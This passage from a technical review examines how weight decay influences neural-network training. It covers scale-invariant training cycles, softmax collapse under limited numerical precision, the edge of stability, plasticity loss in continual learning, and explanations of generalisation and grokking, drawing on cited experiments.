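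Lobacheva and colleagues observed repeated breakdowns of this kind. They trained a small, fully scale-invariant convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with λ = 0.001 and a constant learning rate, without momentum or augmentation. Early in each cycle, the loss and its gradients were large and the weights grew. When the training error approached zero, the gradients became too small to offset weight decay and the weights shrank. This raised the effective learning rate until a few large steps moved the network out of its low-loss region. Large gradients then made the weights grow again, which lowered the effective learning rate, and training recovered.

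At a learning rate of 0.01, one such breakdown came at epoch 200. It didn't happen when Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the norm of the weights from epoch 150. When they fixed it from epoch 180, by which time training was already becoming unstable, the loss rose once and recovered, and training didn't break down again. This shows that the shrinking norm caused the breakdowns.

These cycles occurred in experiments with learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3, and were shorter at higher rates. They also occurred with momentum, augmentation and ordinary trainable output layers. Most practical runs don't show them because the learning rate falls during training and the run ends too soon. Augmentation also delays them by making it harder to reach a low training loss. The cycles can have some benefit, since test error fell after each of the early breakdowns and ended lower than in the runs with a fixed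 norm.

Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derived an exact rule for how the effective step changes. Let Φ be η/((1 − ηλ)‖w‖²), which is almost the same as the effective learning rate. For SGD,

next Φ = BΦ/(1 + Φ²g²),

where, if λ is constant,

B = (next η/η) / [(1 − ηλ)(1 − λ × next η)].

B combines the effects of the schedule and decay, while the denominator accounts for the slowdown from growing weights. If B is at most 1, the effective step can't grow. With a constant learning rate and any positive λ, B is above 1. In the example, B is about 1.0001, so Φ stays constant when Φg = √(B − 1) = 0.01, the balance found earlier. Dividing the learning rate by ten makes B about 0.1 for one step, so the turn immediately drops tenfold. It then recovers slowly as the weights shrink towards their new balance, where they turn only √10 times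 more slowly than before the cut.

Amin and colleagues also solved a simple normalised regression problem exactly and found that its balance point is unstable. Small deviations from it grow by a factor of √(1 + a − a²) per step, where a = 1 − ηλ. With the example's settings, deviations grow by 0.0025% per step, so one would take about 28,000 steps, or 71 epochs, to double. This is slow enough that a falling learning rate can limit the growth. Li and Arora give a toy problem in which training reaches the global minimum with either normalisation or weight decay, but not with both.

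In another experiment, Amin and colleagues kept B constant throughout training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy peaked at B = 1 and dropped by more than 20 points when B was 2% higher or lower. They conclude that B controls training, but a 2% change in B is very large here. At B = 1.02, the balance makes the weights turn by 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees, at every step. At B = 0.98, the effective step shrinks by at least 2% per step and is almost zero within 1,000 steps.

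The peak also doesn't show that decay is beneficial. Training with a constant learning rate and no decay gives B = 1, and for scale-invariant weights, all schedules with the same B and the same initial Φ follow the same path. The best runs were therefore equivalent, in their normalised layers, to this kind of training. Typical decay settings give values of B so close to 1 that we can't use differences of 2% to determine whether they are better than no decay.

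### Would a retuned schedule do as well?

For scale-invariant weights, a learning-rate schedule can in theory replace weight decay, and the experiments with copied norms and exponential schedules support this. Li and Arora report improving the exponential schedule on CIFAR-10 by combining it with a cosine curve. Weight decay is a convenient way to get the effect of such a schedule, and it keeps the weights from growing too large for the computer to represent.

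Ordinary tuning may still miss an equally good schedule, because it usually compares learning rates that stay constant or fall. Raising a constant rate helps while the weights have barely grown, but eventually they turn by 1/√(2t) radians at step t, whatever the constant rate. D'Angelo and colleagues found that ResNet-18 did best on test data when they combined weight decay with a high learning rate, though their runs don't isolate the effect on training fit.

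### Can the effective learning rate explain AlexNet?

AlexNet had no batch normalisation, and D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the effective-rate argument is justified only under scale invariance. But they matched the training loss of a language model by copying its effective learning rate. Kosson and colleagues also found that the weights of transformers without full scale invariance often rotate at nearly the predicted speed. The account can work outside its assumptions, but there is a reason to doubt that it works for AlexNet.

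AlexNet is roughly eight layers of weights with rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, if we ignore the biases. Doubling all the weights multiplies the outputs by 2⁸ and their slope with respect to the weights by 2⁷. If an image is still clearly misclassified, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the outputs doesn't vanish as the outputs grow, so the gradient on that image also grows by roughly 2⁷. The weights are only twice as long, so a step at the same learning rate turns them about 64 times as far. In a normalised network, doubling the weights would make such a step turn them a quarter as far.

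Decay would thus make a network like this turn more slowly, at least on the images it still gets wrong. If decay lowered AlexNet's training error, it probably did so another way, for example by keeping the steps from getting too large. Nobody seems to have repeated the norm-copying experiment on AlexNet, so the cause remains unknown.

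## Can weight decay stop training from breaking down?

A network can fall short of its best possible fit to the training data because training fails partway. The loss may jump and never recover, or the network may lose its ability to learn. Weight decay prevents some of these failures, so it can improve the fit that training reaches even though it can't improve the best possible fit.

### Why the outputs keep growing

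A classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a given example, the margin m is the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. The probability of the correct class is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

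Training data are separable for a network if some setting of its weights classifies every example correctly. Once training has found such a setting, scaling up the network's scores always lowers the loss. With two classes, doubling the scores doubles the margin, and margins of 2, 4, 8 and 16 give losses of about 0.13, 0.018, 0.0003 and 0.0000001. The predicted classes stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but gradient descent keeps making the weights larger.

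Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) measured this push in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained small fully connected networks and one-layer transformers on arithmetic with remainders, without weight decay. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates increasingly pointed in the direction that only scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction rose to 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment. Weight decay pulls the weights in the opposite direction, scaling them down.

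The optimiser affects how fast the margin grows. For a single weight that equals the margin m of a single example, plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 needs about 160 million steps to bring m to 16.6, because the gradient shrinks as e^(−m). Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so it reaches the same margin in tens of thousands of steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

Under plain gradient descent with a decay of λ = 0.0005, this weight settles at about 5.8, where the decay and the gradient balance. The loss there is 0.003, slightly higher than it would eventually be without decay, as the monotonicity proof implies.

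### Rounding errors in the loss

Large margins cause numerical problems because computers store numbers with limited precision. Standard software subtracts the largest score from every score before applying softmax, to avoid enormous exponentials. For a correctly classified example, the correct class then contributes exactly 1 to the sum and the other classes together contribute e^(−m). If e^(−m) is too small, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct class is then 1, and both the loss and the gradient for that class's score become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

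Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the margins at which it happens in three common number formats:

| Format | Margin at which the gradient vanishes | True probability left for the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| float32 (32 bits) | 16.6 | 6 in 100 million |
| float64 (64 bits) | 36.7 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

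In one of their examples, the scores are 9, −9 and −9 and the first class is correct. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard float32 software returns zero. The gradients for the two wrong classes stay nonzero because the software computes them without adding anything to 1. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this collapse by absorption from collapse by underflow, in which an exponential itself becomes too small to represent. In float32, underflow begins at a margin of about 88.

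Prieto and colleagues tested whether rounding stopped their networks from learning. Without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the gradients of many training examples became zero. This happened later when they computed the softmax in float64 and earlier in float16. They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. The networks then generalised without weight decay even though their weights grew substantially, so large weights alone did not prevent learning.

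These experiments show that a failure was avoided, but not that the networks fit the training data better, since they already classified every training example correctly. Softmax collapse directly affects only examples that a network gets right with high confidence, though it can damage the fit to others indirectly, for instance through a sudden jump in the weights.

Barron and colleagues explain how such jumps arise with Adam. Once all the margins in a batch exceed the rounding limit, the gradients shrink almost to zero, and so does Adam's running average of squared gradients. Later, weight decay or the leftover gradients from the wrong classes may bring a few examples back below the limit. Those examples produce sizeable gradients again, Adam divides them by a tiny denominator, and the step is so large that the loss spikes.

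Weight decay can therefore help trigger the spikes, and it doesn't always keep the margin below the rounding limit. Under AdamW, the weights stop moving when

g/(|g| + ε) = −λw,

where g is the gradient for one weight and ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator. If g is much smaller than ε, this means |g| ≈ ελ|w|. Because g shrinks as e^(−m), Barron and colleagues estimate that the margin stops at about ln(1/ε). For the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, just above the float32 limit of 16.6.

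In a test on a small transformer that learned addition with remainders, the training loss still spiked repeatedly at the usual ε, even with a strong decay of λ = 1. With an ε of at least 10⁻⁷, which puts the balance below the rounding limit, training settled without spikes. Weaker decay gives less protection, because reducing λ to 0.01 with weights of the same size would raise the balancing margin by 4.6.

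Correcting the arithmetic works better. Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss so that the software never adds e^(−m) directly to 1, and the spikes disappeared whether or not they used weight decay. In one run without decay, a spike at about step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the same network with the corrected loss reached 85%. They note that such extreme margins are uncommon in large-scale training, so softmax collapse is probably not the main reason decay helps large models.

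### Language-model training in bfloat16

D'Angelo and colleagues found a failure in a more typical setting. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. The model read sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient to prevent sudden large steps.

The experiment compared two number formats, bfloat16 and float32. Bfloat16 covers the same range as float32 but has only 7 bits for the fraction instead of 23. Its rounding error grows with the size of the number. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, but between 128 and 256 the format can represent only whole numbers, so 199.8 and 200.2 both become 200.

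| Training run | Outcome |
|---|---|
| bfloat16, no decay | All three random starts diverged late in training and did not recover |
| float32, no decay | Stable |
| bfloat16, with decay | Stable |
| bfloat16, learning rate lowered to 0.0006 | Stable, but slower training |

The float32 runs show that the failure depended on low precision. Weight decay prevented the failure in bfloat16. It also gave a lower final training loss than reducing the learning rate did, but the learning rate also differed in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from decay.

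A learning-rate schedule did not provide the same protection. In an experiment with a shorter context, D'Angelo and colleagues trained without decay on a schedule that copied the effective learning rate of a run with decay. The loss curves matched in float32, but in bfloat16 the run without decay diverged midway. The two methods make the weights change direction at similar speeds, but only decay keeps the weights small. This suggests that large weights or the large intermediate values they produce caused the divergence, although D'Angelo and colleagues did not trace it to a particular calculation.

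### The edge of stability

Even with perfect arithmetic, training can become unstable if the steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. For a single weight w with loss ½Sw², where S is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.02 and S = 90, the factor is −0.8, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer each time. With S = 110, the factor is −1.2, so each jump is longer than the last. The weight converges only if S is below 2/η, which is 100 here.

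In neural networks, the largest curvature of the loss, called sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Sharpness then usually hovers near this limit, and the loss keeps falling over many steps, though some individual steps raise it. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Training doesn't diverge because the growing jumps in the weights push them towards regions where the loss is less sharp.

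Saether and colleagues studied how weight decay changes this process. They trained networks by gradient descent, computing each step from all 5,000 images in a subset of CIFAR-10, so there was no gradient noise. In both fully connected and convolutional networks, sharpness rose more slowly with weight decay, and training reached the edge of stability later. In the convolutional networks, decay also damped the oscillations in sharpness there. The oscillations later became erratic as more directions reached the curvature limit, and stronger decay delayed this too.

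The fully connected network behaved differently. Saether and colleagues trained it with 200 hidden units, η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02. The penalty adds λ to the curvature, so the expected limit for the sharpness of the unpenalised loss was 2/η − λ, or 99.98, but the sharpness settled near 80. Six random starts gave similar results.

At a constant curvature of 80, each jump would be about 40% shorter than the one before, and the loss should soon fall at every step. But after the sharpness levelled off around step 7,000, individual steps often raised the loss, although the loss kept falling overall. Saether and colleagues therefore warn that sharpness below the usual limit doesn't prove that training is stable.

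Their explanation is that decay affects sharpness by moving the whole weight vector. Let ∇S be the direction in which sharpness rises fastest, and ηα the amount by which an ordinary gradient step raises it. Decay moves the weights by −ηλw, which changes sharpness by about −ηλ(w·∇S). The two effects cancel when w·∇S = α/λ. Saether and colleagues derive almost the same condition, with an additional λ on the right-hand side. With enough decay, the fully connected network met this condition before its sharpness reached the usual limit, but the convolutional network did not at any decay strength they examined. This explains the lower sharpness, but doesn't fully explain why the loss kept oscillating, because the model predicts no steady size for the jumps beyond this point.

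In these experiments, weight decay changed the training curve but did not prevent a failure, because networks without decay also continued to train at the edge of stability. Saether and colleagues don't report that decay improved the final training fit. Slower sharpening might allow a higher learning rate, but they used only one rate for each architecture. We also don't know whether the results hold for large networks trained on small batches.

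### Learning one task after another

Some networks train well at first but gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which concerns performance on old tasks. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can't optimise its training objective as effectively as a newly initialised network. Other researchers also use the term for networks that fit new tasks but predict poorly on unseen examples.

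Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network with about 9.6 million weights on 800 versions of MNIST, one after another. For each version, they chose a new random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to all 60,000 training images. The network saw each of these images once, and they recorded whether it classified the image correctly before they updated the weights on that image. Accuracy measured this way rose over the first few versions and then fell steadily. With a learning rate of 0.01, up to a quarter of the hidden units were "dead" by the end, meaning that they output zero for every image in a sample of 2,000.

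An L2 penalty stopped the weights from growing and reduced the decline in accuracy but did not eliminate it. It worked only within a small range of λ, and other values made the decline worse. Accuracy was always measured on an image before the network had trained on it, so the result shows better learning from new training data rather than a better fit to a fixed dataset.

Dead units help explain why the L2 penalty was not enough. When a rectified unit's weighted input is negative, no gradient reaches its incoming weights. Shrinking those weights and the bias by the same factor makes the input less negative but can't make it positive. In Dohare and colleagues' networks, the share of dead units kept rising despite the penalty. Shrinking the weights and adding small random changes to them almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, but only with the right amount of noise.

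Their better-known ImageNet experiment used a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two classes of images. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen close to or below that of a linear network. With an L2 penalty, accuracy kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. These are test accuracies, so they don't separate a failure to fit the training images from a failure to generalise.

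Random labels provide a more direct test of training fit. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, repeatedly assigned new random labels to the same images and continued training each time. On MNIST, the training accuracy of a fully connected network without regularisation fell from 100% to chance level within 50 tasks. With an L2 penalty, its accuracy fell just as quickly. Without regularisation, ResNet-18 also lost the ability to fit new labels, but with an L2 penalty its training accuracy remained nearly perfect on both CIFAR-10 and a larger image dataset.

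The ResNet-18 result is the strongest evidence in this area that an L2 penalty can improve training accuracy, because it measures the fit to examples that the network trained on repeatedly. But the penalty didn't preserve the fully connected network's ability to fit training examples, or a small transformer's ability to memorise random text. Liu and Mou suggest that dead units and the lack of skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, may explain the failure in the fully connected network.

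*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) tested an L2 penalty with Adam, a combination that is not equivalent to weight decay, and found a similar split between tasks. The penalty greatly reduced the loss of plasticity on shuffled MNIST images, but networks still lost a lot of plasticity on randomly labelled MNIST and CIFAR images. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their random starting values instead of zero worked consistently across all the tasks. This suggests that keeping the weights small isn't enough and that the variety in the initial weights also matters.

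Lyle and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss, including growing weights, dead units and almost linear units. They found that combining layer normalisation with weight decay was highly effective across a range of artificial tasks. Liu and Mou's fully connected network also had layer normalisation, so even this combination can fail. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) emphasises another cause, which is that the loss surface has fewer directions with substantial curvature when a new task begins. Its regulariser, which combines an L2 penalty with a term aimed at this problem, matched or outperformed existing methods.

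In normalised networks, the effective learning rate falls as the weights grow, so weight decay may help partly by limiting that fall. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that keeping this rate from falling too far reduces plasticity loss, and that raising it again can restore useful learning. A suitable learning-rate schedule may therefore provide some of the same benefit, as in training on a single dataset.

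Reinforcement learning can cause similar problems even when the task stays the same, because the data change as the agent's behaviour changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Without regularisation, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. An L2 penalty reduced the decline, but it had to be strong, and the resulting small weights kept the robot from settling on the best ways of walking.

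Preventing plasticity loss is a less likely explanation for weight decay's benefits when a network trains on one fixed dataset. Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss builds up over many tasks and may not occur over a small number. Lyle and colleagues found that it was much milder when the labels changed gradually, and that replacing 1% of them at a time barely affected training. AlexNet trained on the same photographs with the same labels throughout, so these experiments give little reason to think that weight decay lowered its training error by preserving plasticity.

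## Why does test accuracy rise when the training data are already fitted?

Even when an image classifier fits every training example without weight decay, adding decay often lowers its test error. There are two main explanations. The noise explanation is that decay keeps the gradient noise of SGD from vanishing, and this noise steers training towards functions that predict well. The penalty explanation is that pulling the weights towards zero is enough by itself, because it favours perfect fits with small weights or some related property.

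Neither explanation requires that weight decay lower the training loss. In the noise explanation, decay helps because it stops the training loss from falling to zero.

### Why gradient noise persists

D'Angelo and colleagues give the most detailed version of the noise explanation. In a classifier with two classes and a single output h, the gradient from one image is the derivative of the loss with respect to h, multiplied by the derivatives of h with respect to the weights. The magnitude of the first factor is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. It is 0.1 for an image that the network gets right with 90% confidence, and 0.0001 at 99.99%.

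Without weight decay, the network's confidence keeps rising after it has fitted the data, so every image's gradient shrinks towards zero, and so do the differences between batches. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the average squared noise is at most a constant times the training loss, as long as the weight norm and the derivatives of h stay within fixed bounds.

Weight decay stops the weights from growing indefinitely, so at a high constant learning rate the training loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. D'Angelo and colleagues call this loss stabilisation. They saw it in ResNets and in a VGG network without batch normalisation, so it doesn't depend on scale invariance.

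Persistent noise can push the weights in a consistent direction even though it averages to zero. Suppose a network has two weights, its output is uv and the target is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both fit exactly. The derivatives of the output with respect to u and v are v and u, so the squared norm of this Jacobian is u² + v², which is 2 for the first setting and about 16 for the second. Now let the error signal e fluctuate randomly around zero. A step of gradient descent changes u by −ηev and v by −ηeu, which gives

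new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²)(u² − v²).

The imbalance shrinks whatever the sign of e, so the weights drift towards u = v, where the Jacobian norm is smallest. With η = 0.1, the imbalance halves in about 280 steps when the errors are ±0.5, and in nearly 700,000 when they are ±0.01. In this network the squared Jacobian norm equals the squared weight norm, so a penalty on the weights would have the same effect, but the two norms differ in larger networks.

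D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens in deep classifiers. If one averages the functions that the network computes late in a noisy run, they expect the result to be a stationary point of

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖².

Here J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, averaged over the training images, and σ is the typical size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first two terms are the usual penalised loss. The last term is a penalty that is not in the training objective, and its strength depends on η and λ because both affect σ.

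Earlier theorems of this kind covered regression with random noise deliberately added to the labels. For cross-entropy, D'Angelo and colleagues treat the noise as Gaussian, neglect the average gradient, and assume that σ is about the same for every image. They check the last assumption numerically but don't prove the conjecture.

### Tests of the noise explanation

Their most informative experiment compares networks with the same penalised loss. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs at a large or a small learning rate, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same λ ended with the same weight norm and training cross-entropy but different test errors, and only runs that had started with a large learning rate reached the lowest test error. Neither the penalised loss nor the weight norm therefore determines how well the network predicts.

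This result also weakens explanations based on confidence, because equal cross-entropy means that the networks fitted the training images about equally well on average.

In another experiment, D'Angelo and colleagues removed all differences in norm by making ResNet-18 scale-invariant and resetting its weights to a norm of 1 after every step. Test error still depended on the learning rate in the first 100 epochs and was lowest at an intermediate rate.

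They then varied η and λ together, without momentum or data augmentation, and measured a running average of each run's weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, settings with the same product ηλ had similar test errors and Jacobian norms. They put the best product near 0.005 and report that larger products regularise too much. However, the highest learning rate and decay they list are 0.25 and 0.02, whose product is 0.005, so none of the listed settings has a larger product.

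For CIFAR-10, their published error rates can be grouped by ηλ:

| ηλ | Learning rates | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001, 0.01 | 34%, 21% |
| 0.00005 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 15%, 16%, 13%, 13% |
| 0.00025 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05, 0.1 | 10%, 9% |
| 0.00075 | 0.1, 0.15 | 9%, 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.0015 | 0.15 | 13% |

Test error is U-shaped as a function of the product of learning rate and weight decay. It is lowest when the product is between about 0.0002 and 0.001, well below the best product for Tiny-ImageNet. The product predicts test error well near the optimum but not at 0.00001, where the two test errors differ by 13 points. It also can't explain the differences between runs without weight decay, because their product is always zero but their test error depended strongly on the learning rate.

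The Jacobian norm, by contrast, falls steadily as ηλ increases, even where test error is rising again. This is compatible with the conjecture, because a useful penalty that becomes too strong keeps reducing the quantity it penalises while test error rises. But any other quantity that falls steadily with ηλ would fit the test errors equally well, and none of these experiments changed the Jacobian norm alone.

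D'Angelo and colleagues checked that the running average of the weights represents the average function by also averaging the predictions of networks saved every ten epochs. The two methods gave test errors within one percentage point of each other in 41 of 56 settings, and differed by at most six points.

One result goes against the conjecture. Most practical runs end with a low learning rate instead of averaging the weights. When D'Angelo and colleagues ended their runs this way, the Jacobian norm still fell during each run, but the ranking of the runs reversed, so that higher initial learning rates led to larger Jacobian norms. They suggest that lowering the learning rate and removing weight decay changes the noise and therefore the solution that training approaches. That may be right, but the conjecture still doesn't predict the Jacobian norm of a network trained in the usual way.

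### Small decay and long training

The rising left side of the U may partly reflect short training. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) reports that the time networks took to reach their best test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/λ, and under plain SGD to 1/(ηλ). This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation, and a wide residual network.

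With a fixed number of epochs, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate weight decay coefficient λ. When training time was proportional to 1/λ, test accuracy improved as λ fell and then levelled off. A small positive λ was often still better than zero, even when the run without decay lasted longer.

The wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD and no augmentation reached its best accuracy after between 0.01/(ηλ) and 0.1/(ηλ) epochs. For a 100-epoch run, the best ηλ would therefore be between 0.0001 and 0.001. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and got their lowest errors in almost the same range. The networks differ, so the agreement is only rough, but it suggests that the best ηλ depends on the training budget as well as on the amount of noise. With ηλ at 0.00001, the same rule would require 1,000 to 10,000 epochs.

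These results give some support to both explanations. The good performance at very small λ resembles what happens in the linear theory, where a vanishing penalty selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. In that theory, weaker decay also takes longer to have its effect. But test accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell before training had converged, and in those cases the best network wasn't the one that minimised the penalised loss.

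Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari derive an extreme version of this for infinitely wide networks with squared loss, using an unproved conjecture about such networks. Decay gradually slows learning and shrinks the networks' outputs. Performance peaks at a time of order 1/λ, and the outputs eventually go to zero, so the benefit of decay is temporary.

### When decay matters most

Weight decay seems to matter more early in training than at the end, which suggests that it does not work only by changing the final minimum. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched decay on or off partway through 200 epochs. ResNet-18 reached the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they stopped decay after about 100 epochs as when they kept it throughout. Starting decay at epoch 50 gave a test error of 7% instead of 5%, although the network was then minimising the same penalised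 loss as one with decay from the start.

They also applied decay in windows of 50 epochs. The middle column below, calculated from their learning-rate schedule, gives the sum of ηλ over each window relative to the first window.

| Epochs with decay | Total decay relative to the first window | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 100% | 1.92 points |
| 25–75 | 47% | 1.39 points |
| 50–100 | 22% | 0.24 points |

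Golatkar and colleagues conclude that decay steers the network into a region with many good solutions during a critical period early in training. The weights kept moving after they switched decay on or off, so the network wasn't stuck. Decay in the first 50 epochs led to better predictions than decay in epochs 25 to 75, even though the final norm was larger, which is further evidence against the norm as the explanation. They found similar timing effects without batch normalisation, on CIFAR-100 and in a different convolutional network.

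However, the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, and the decay per step fell with it. About 78% of the run's total decay had taken place by epoch 50 and about 95% by epoch 100, so stopping at epoch 100 removed very little decay, and starting at epoch 50 left out most of it. Their alternative schedule, which divided the learning rate by ten every 60 epochs, had the same problem. A constant learning rate would have separated timing from total decay, but the only one they tried was 0.001, at which test error was almost twice as high, and they call that experiment inconclusive.

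Under the noise explanation, weight decay should matter while the learning rate is high, because later steps are too small to produce much noise. The explanation can therefore account for these results without a critical period.

*Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, 2020) repeated the comparison on three networks and found that the weights grow mainly at the start of training. Early decay prevents this growth, and the weights stay small after it stops. Late decay needs many epochs to undo the growth. Rescaling the weights of networks trained without decay to match the norms seen under early and late decay roughly reproduced the test results of each, as expected if decay acts through the effective learning rate.

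Both teams also tested the popular idea that decay leads to flat minima, where the loss changes little when the weights move. Golatkar and colleagues found sharper minima with decay, by one standard measure of curvature. The peak of this measure during training had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy, compared with only 0.29 for its final value.

Bjorck and colleagues point out that such measures of flatness depend on the size of the weights, because larger weights in a normalised network make the loss look flatter without changing any prediction. They instead multiplied each weight by a random factor close to one and measured how much the loss rose. Networks trained with decay were flatter by this measure, which was the only one of four that consistently agreed with test accuracy.

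### What a penalty could select

The experiments with equal norms rule out the simplest penalty explanation, that the final weight norm alone determines test error, but weight decay can favour properties other than a small norm.

One reason is that weak weight decay favours weights with a large margin relative to their norm. In a three-layer network without biases or normalisation, doubling the weights multiplies the outputs by eight. Suppose two sets of weights with a norm of 1 both classify every training example correctly, with smallest margins of 0.5 and 1. To reach a margin of 8, the first must grow to a norm of about 2.5 and the second only to 2, so the second has a smaller penalty. This argument fails in normalised layers.

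Another possible property is low rank. Suppose the network multiplies an input by uv, the product of two weights. The weights 4 and 1 give the same product as 2 and 2, but the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) is 8.5λ for the first pair and only 4λ for the second. In general, the smallest penalty for a product θ is λ|θ|. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses this identity in its model. The gradient of an ordinary L2 penalty on θ shrinks as θ approaches zero, but the gradient of λ|θ| has the same size for any nonzero θ, so this penalty can remove weak effects entirely. If u and v are matrices, the same calculation gives a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours products of low rank.

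Decay can also make the outputs less sensitive to the inputs. This sensitivity is measured by the Jacobian with respect to the inputs, whereas the noise explanation uses the Jacobian with respect to the weights. Zhang and colleagues (2018) show that when K-FAC uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, decay approximately penalises the average squared output. In a linear network, the output is Ax, a matrix A times the input x. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, the average of ‖Ax‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, which is the squared norm of the input Jacobian.

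The equivalence is exact only for linear networks, but decay greatly reduced the input Jacobian in image classifiers too:

| Network | Optimiser | Squared Jacobian norm without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | SGD | 564 | 142 |
| VGG16 | K-FAC | 498 | 51 |
| ResNet32 | SGD | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| ResNet32 | K-FAC | 2,115 | 64 |

Without batch normalisation, decay also helped K-FAC more than SGD. On CIFAR-10, it raised the test accuracy of VGG16 from 83.85% to 89.81% with K-FAC and from 83.20% to 84.87% with SGD. Among networks with 100% training accuracy, those with a smaller input Jacobian had a smaller gap between training and test loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decay under K-FAC constrains the network's capacity, as an explicit regulariser should. They didn't control the Jacobian directly, so their evidence that a smaller Jacobian narrows the gap is a correlation.

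### Grokking

Grokking is the strongest evidence for the penalty explanation. A network fits its training data, performs badly on test data for thousands of further steps, and then starts to predict well. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 for small algorithmic datasets (*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, 2026). Since the network has already fitted the training data, something other than the training fit must drive the later improvement.

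Musat (2025) argues in *The Geometry of Grokking* that test accuracy rises because weight decay keeps reducing the norm of the weights after the network has fitted the training data. The weights that fit the data perfectly form a surface, and the loss gradient pulls the network back if it leaves this surface. Along the surface the loss is constant, so only decay acts, and the weights move slowly towards a smaller norm. Musat proves this in the limit of infinitely small learning rates and decay. Simulating the predicted motion for a two-layer network reproduced the delayed generalisation. Gradient noise can't explain this result, because the steps in this limit are too small for noise to matter.

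If the slide drives grokking, stronger decay should shorten the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested eight values of λ on arithmetic with remainders modulo 97, with ten random starts each and a learning rate of 0.001:

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps until generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
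| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Increasing λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the time to grokking by a factor of six. The paper's theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ after adjusting for how far the norm has to fall, but the adjusted times still drifted down by about 30%, so the prediction holds only roughly. It implies that grokking at λ = 0.01 would take more than 100,000 steps, so those runs may have been too short. The weights in those runs had shrunk only slightly by the end. Values of λ above 1 mostly prevented generalisation.

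*Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) models the weights' movement towards low-norm fits, once the training data are fitted, as an oscillator with friction. The weights overshoot if there is too little friction and move slowly if there is too much. The paper shows that momentum tuned between these extremes speeds up this movement. Its proposed optimiser first fits the data, then switches to this momentum with weight decay.

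But weight decay isn't necessary for grokking. The networks of Prieto and colleagues generalised without it once their softmax no longer collapsed. Gning and Dohmatob prove that a simple model can grok without weight decay. One of its inputs equals the label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε, and the others are pure noise. The model quickly fits most of the training labels through chance correlations with the noise inputs. It learns the useful input through a product uv, which grows slowly when ε is small, so test accuracy rises later.

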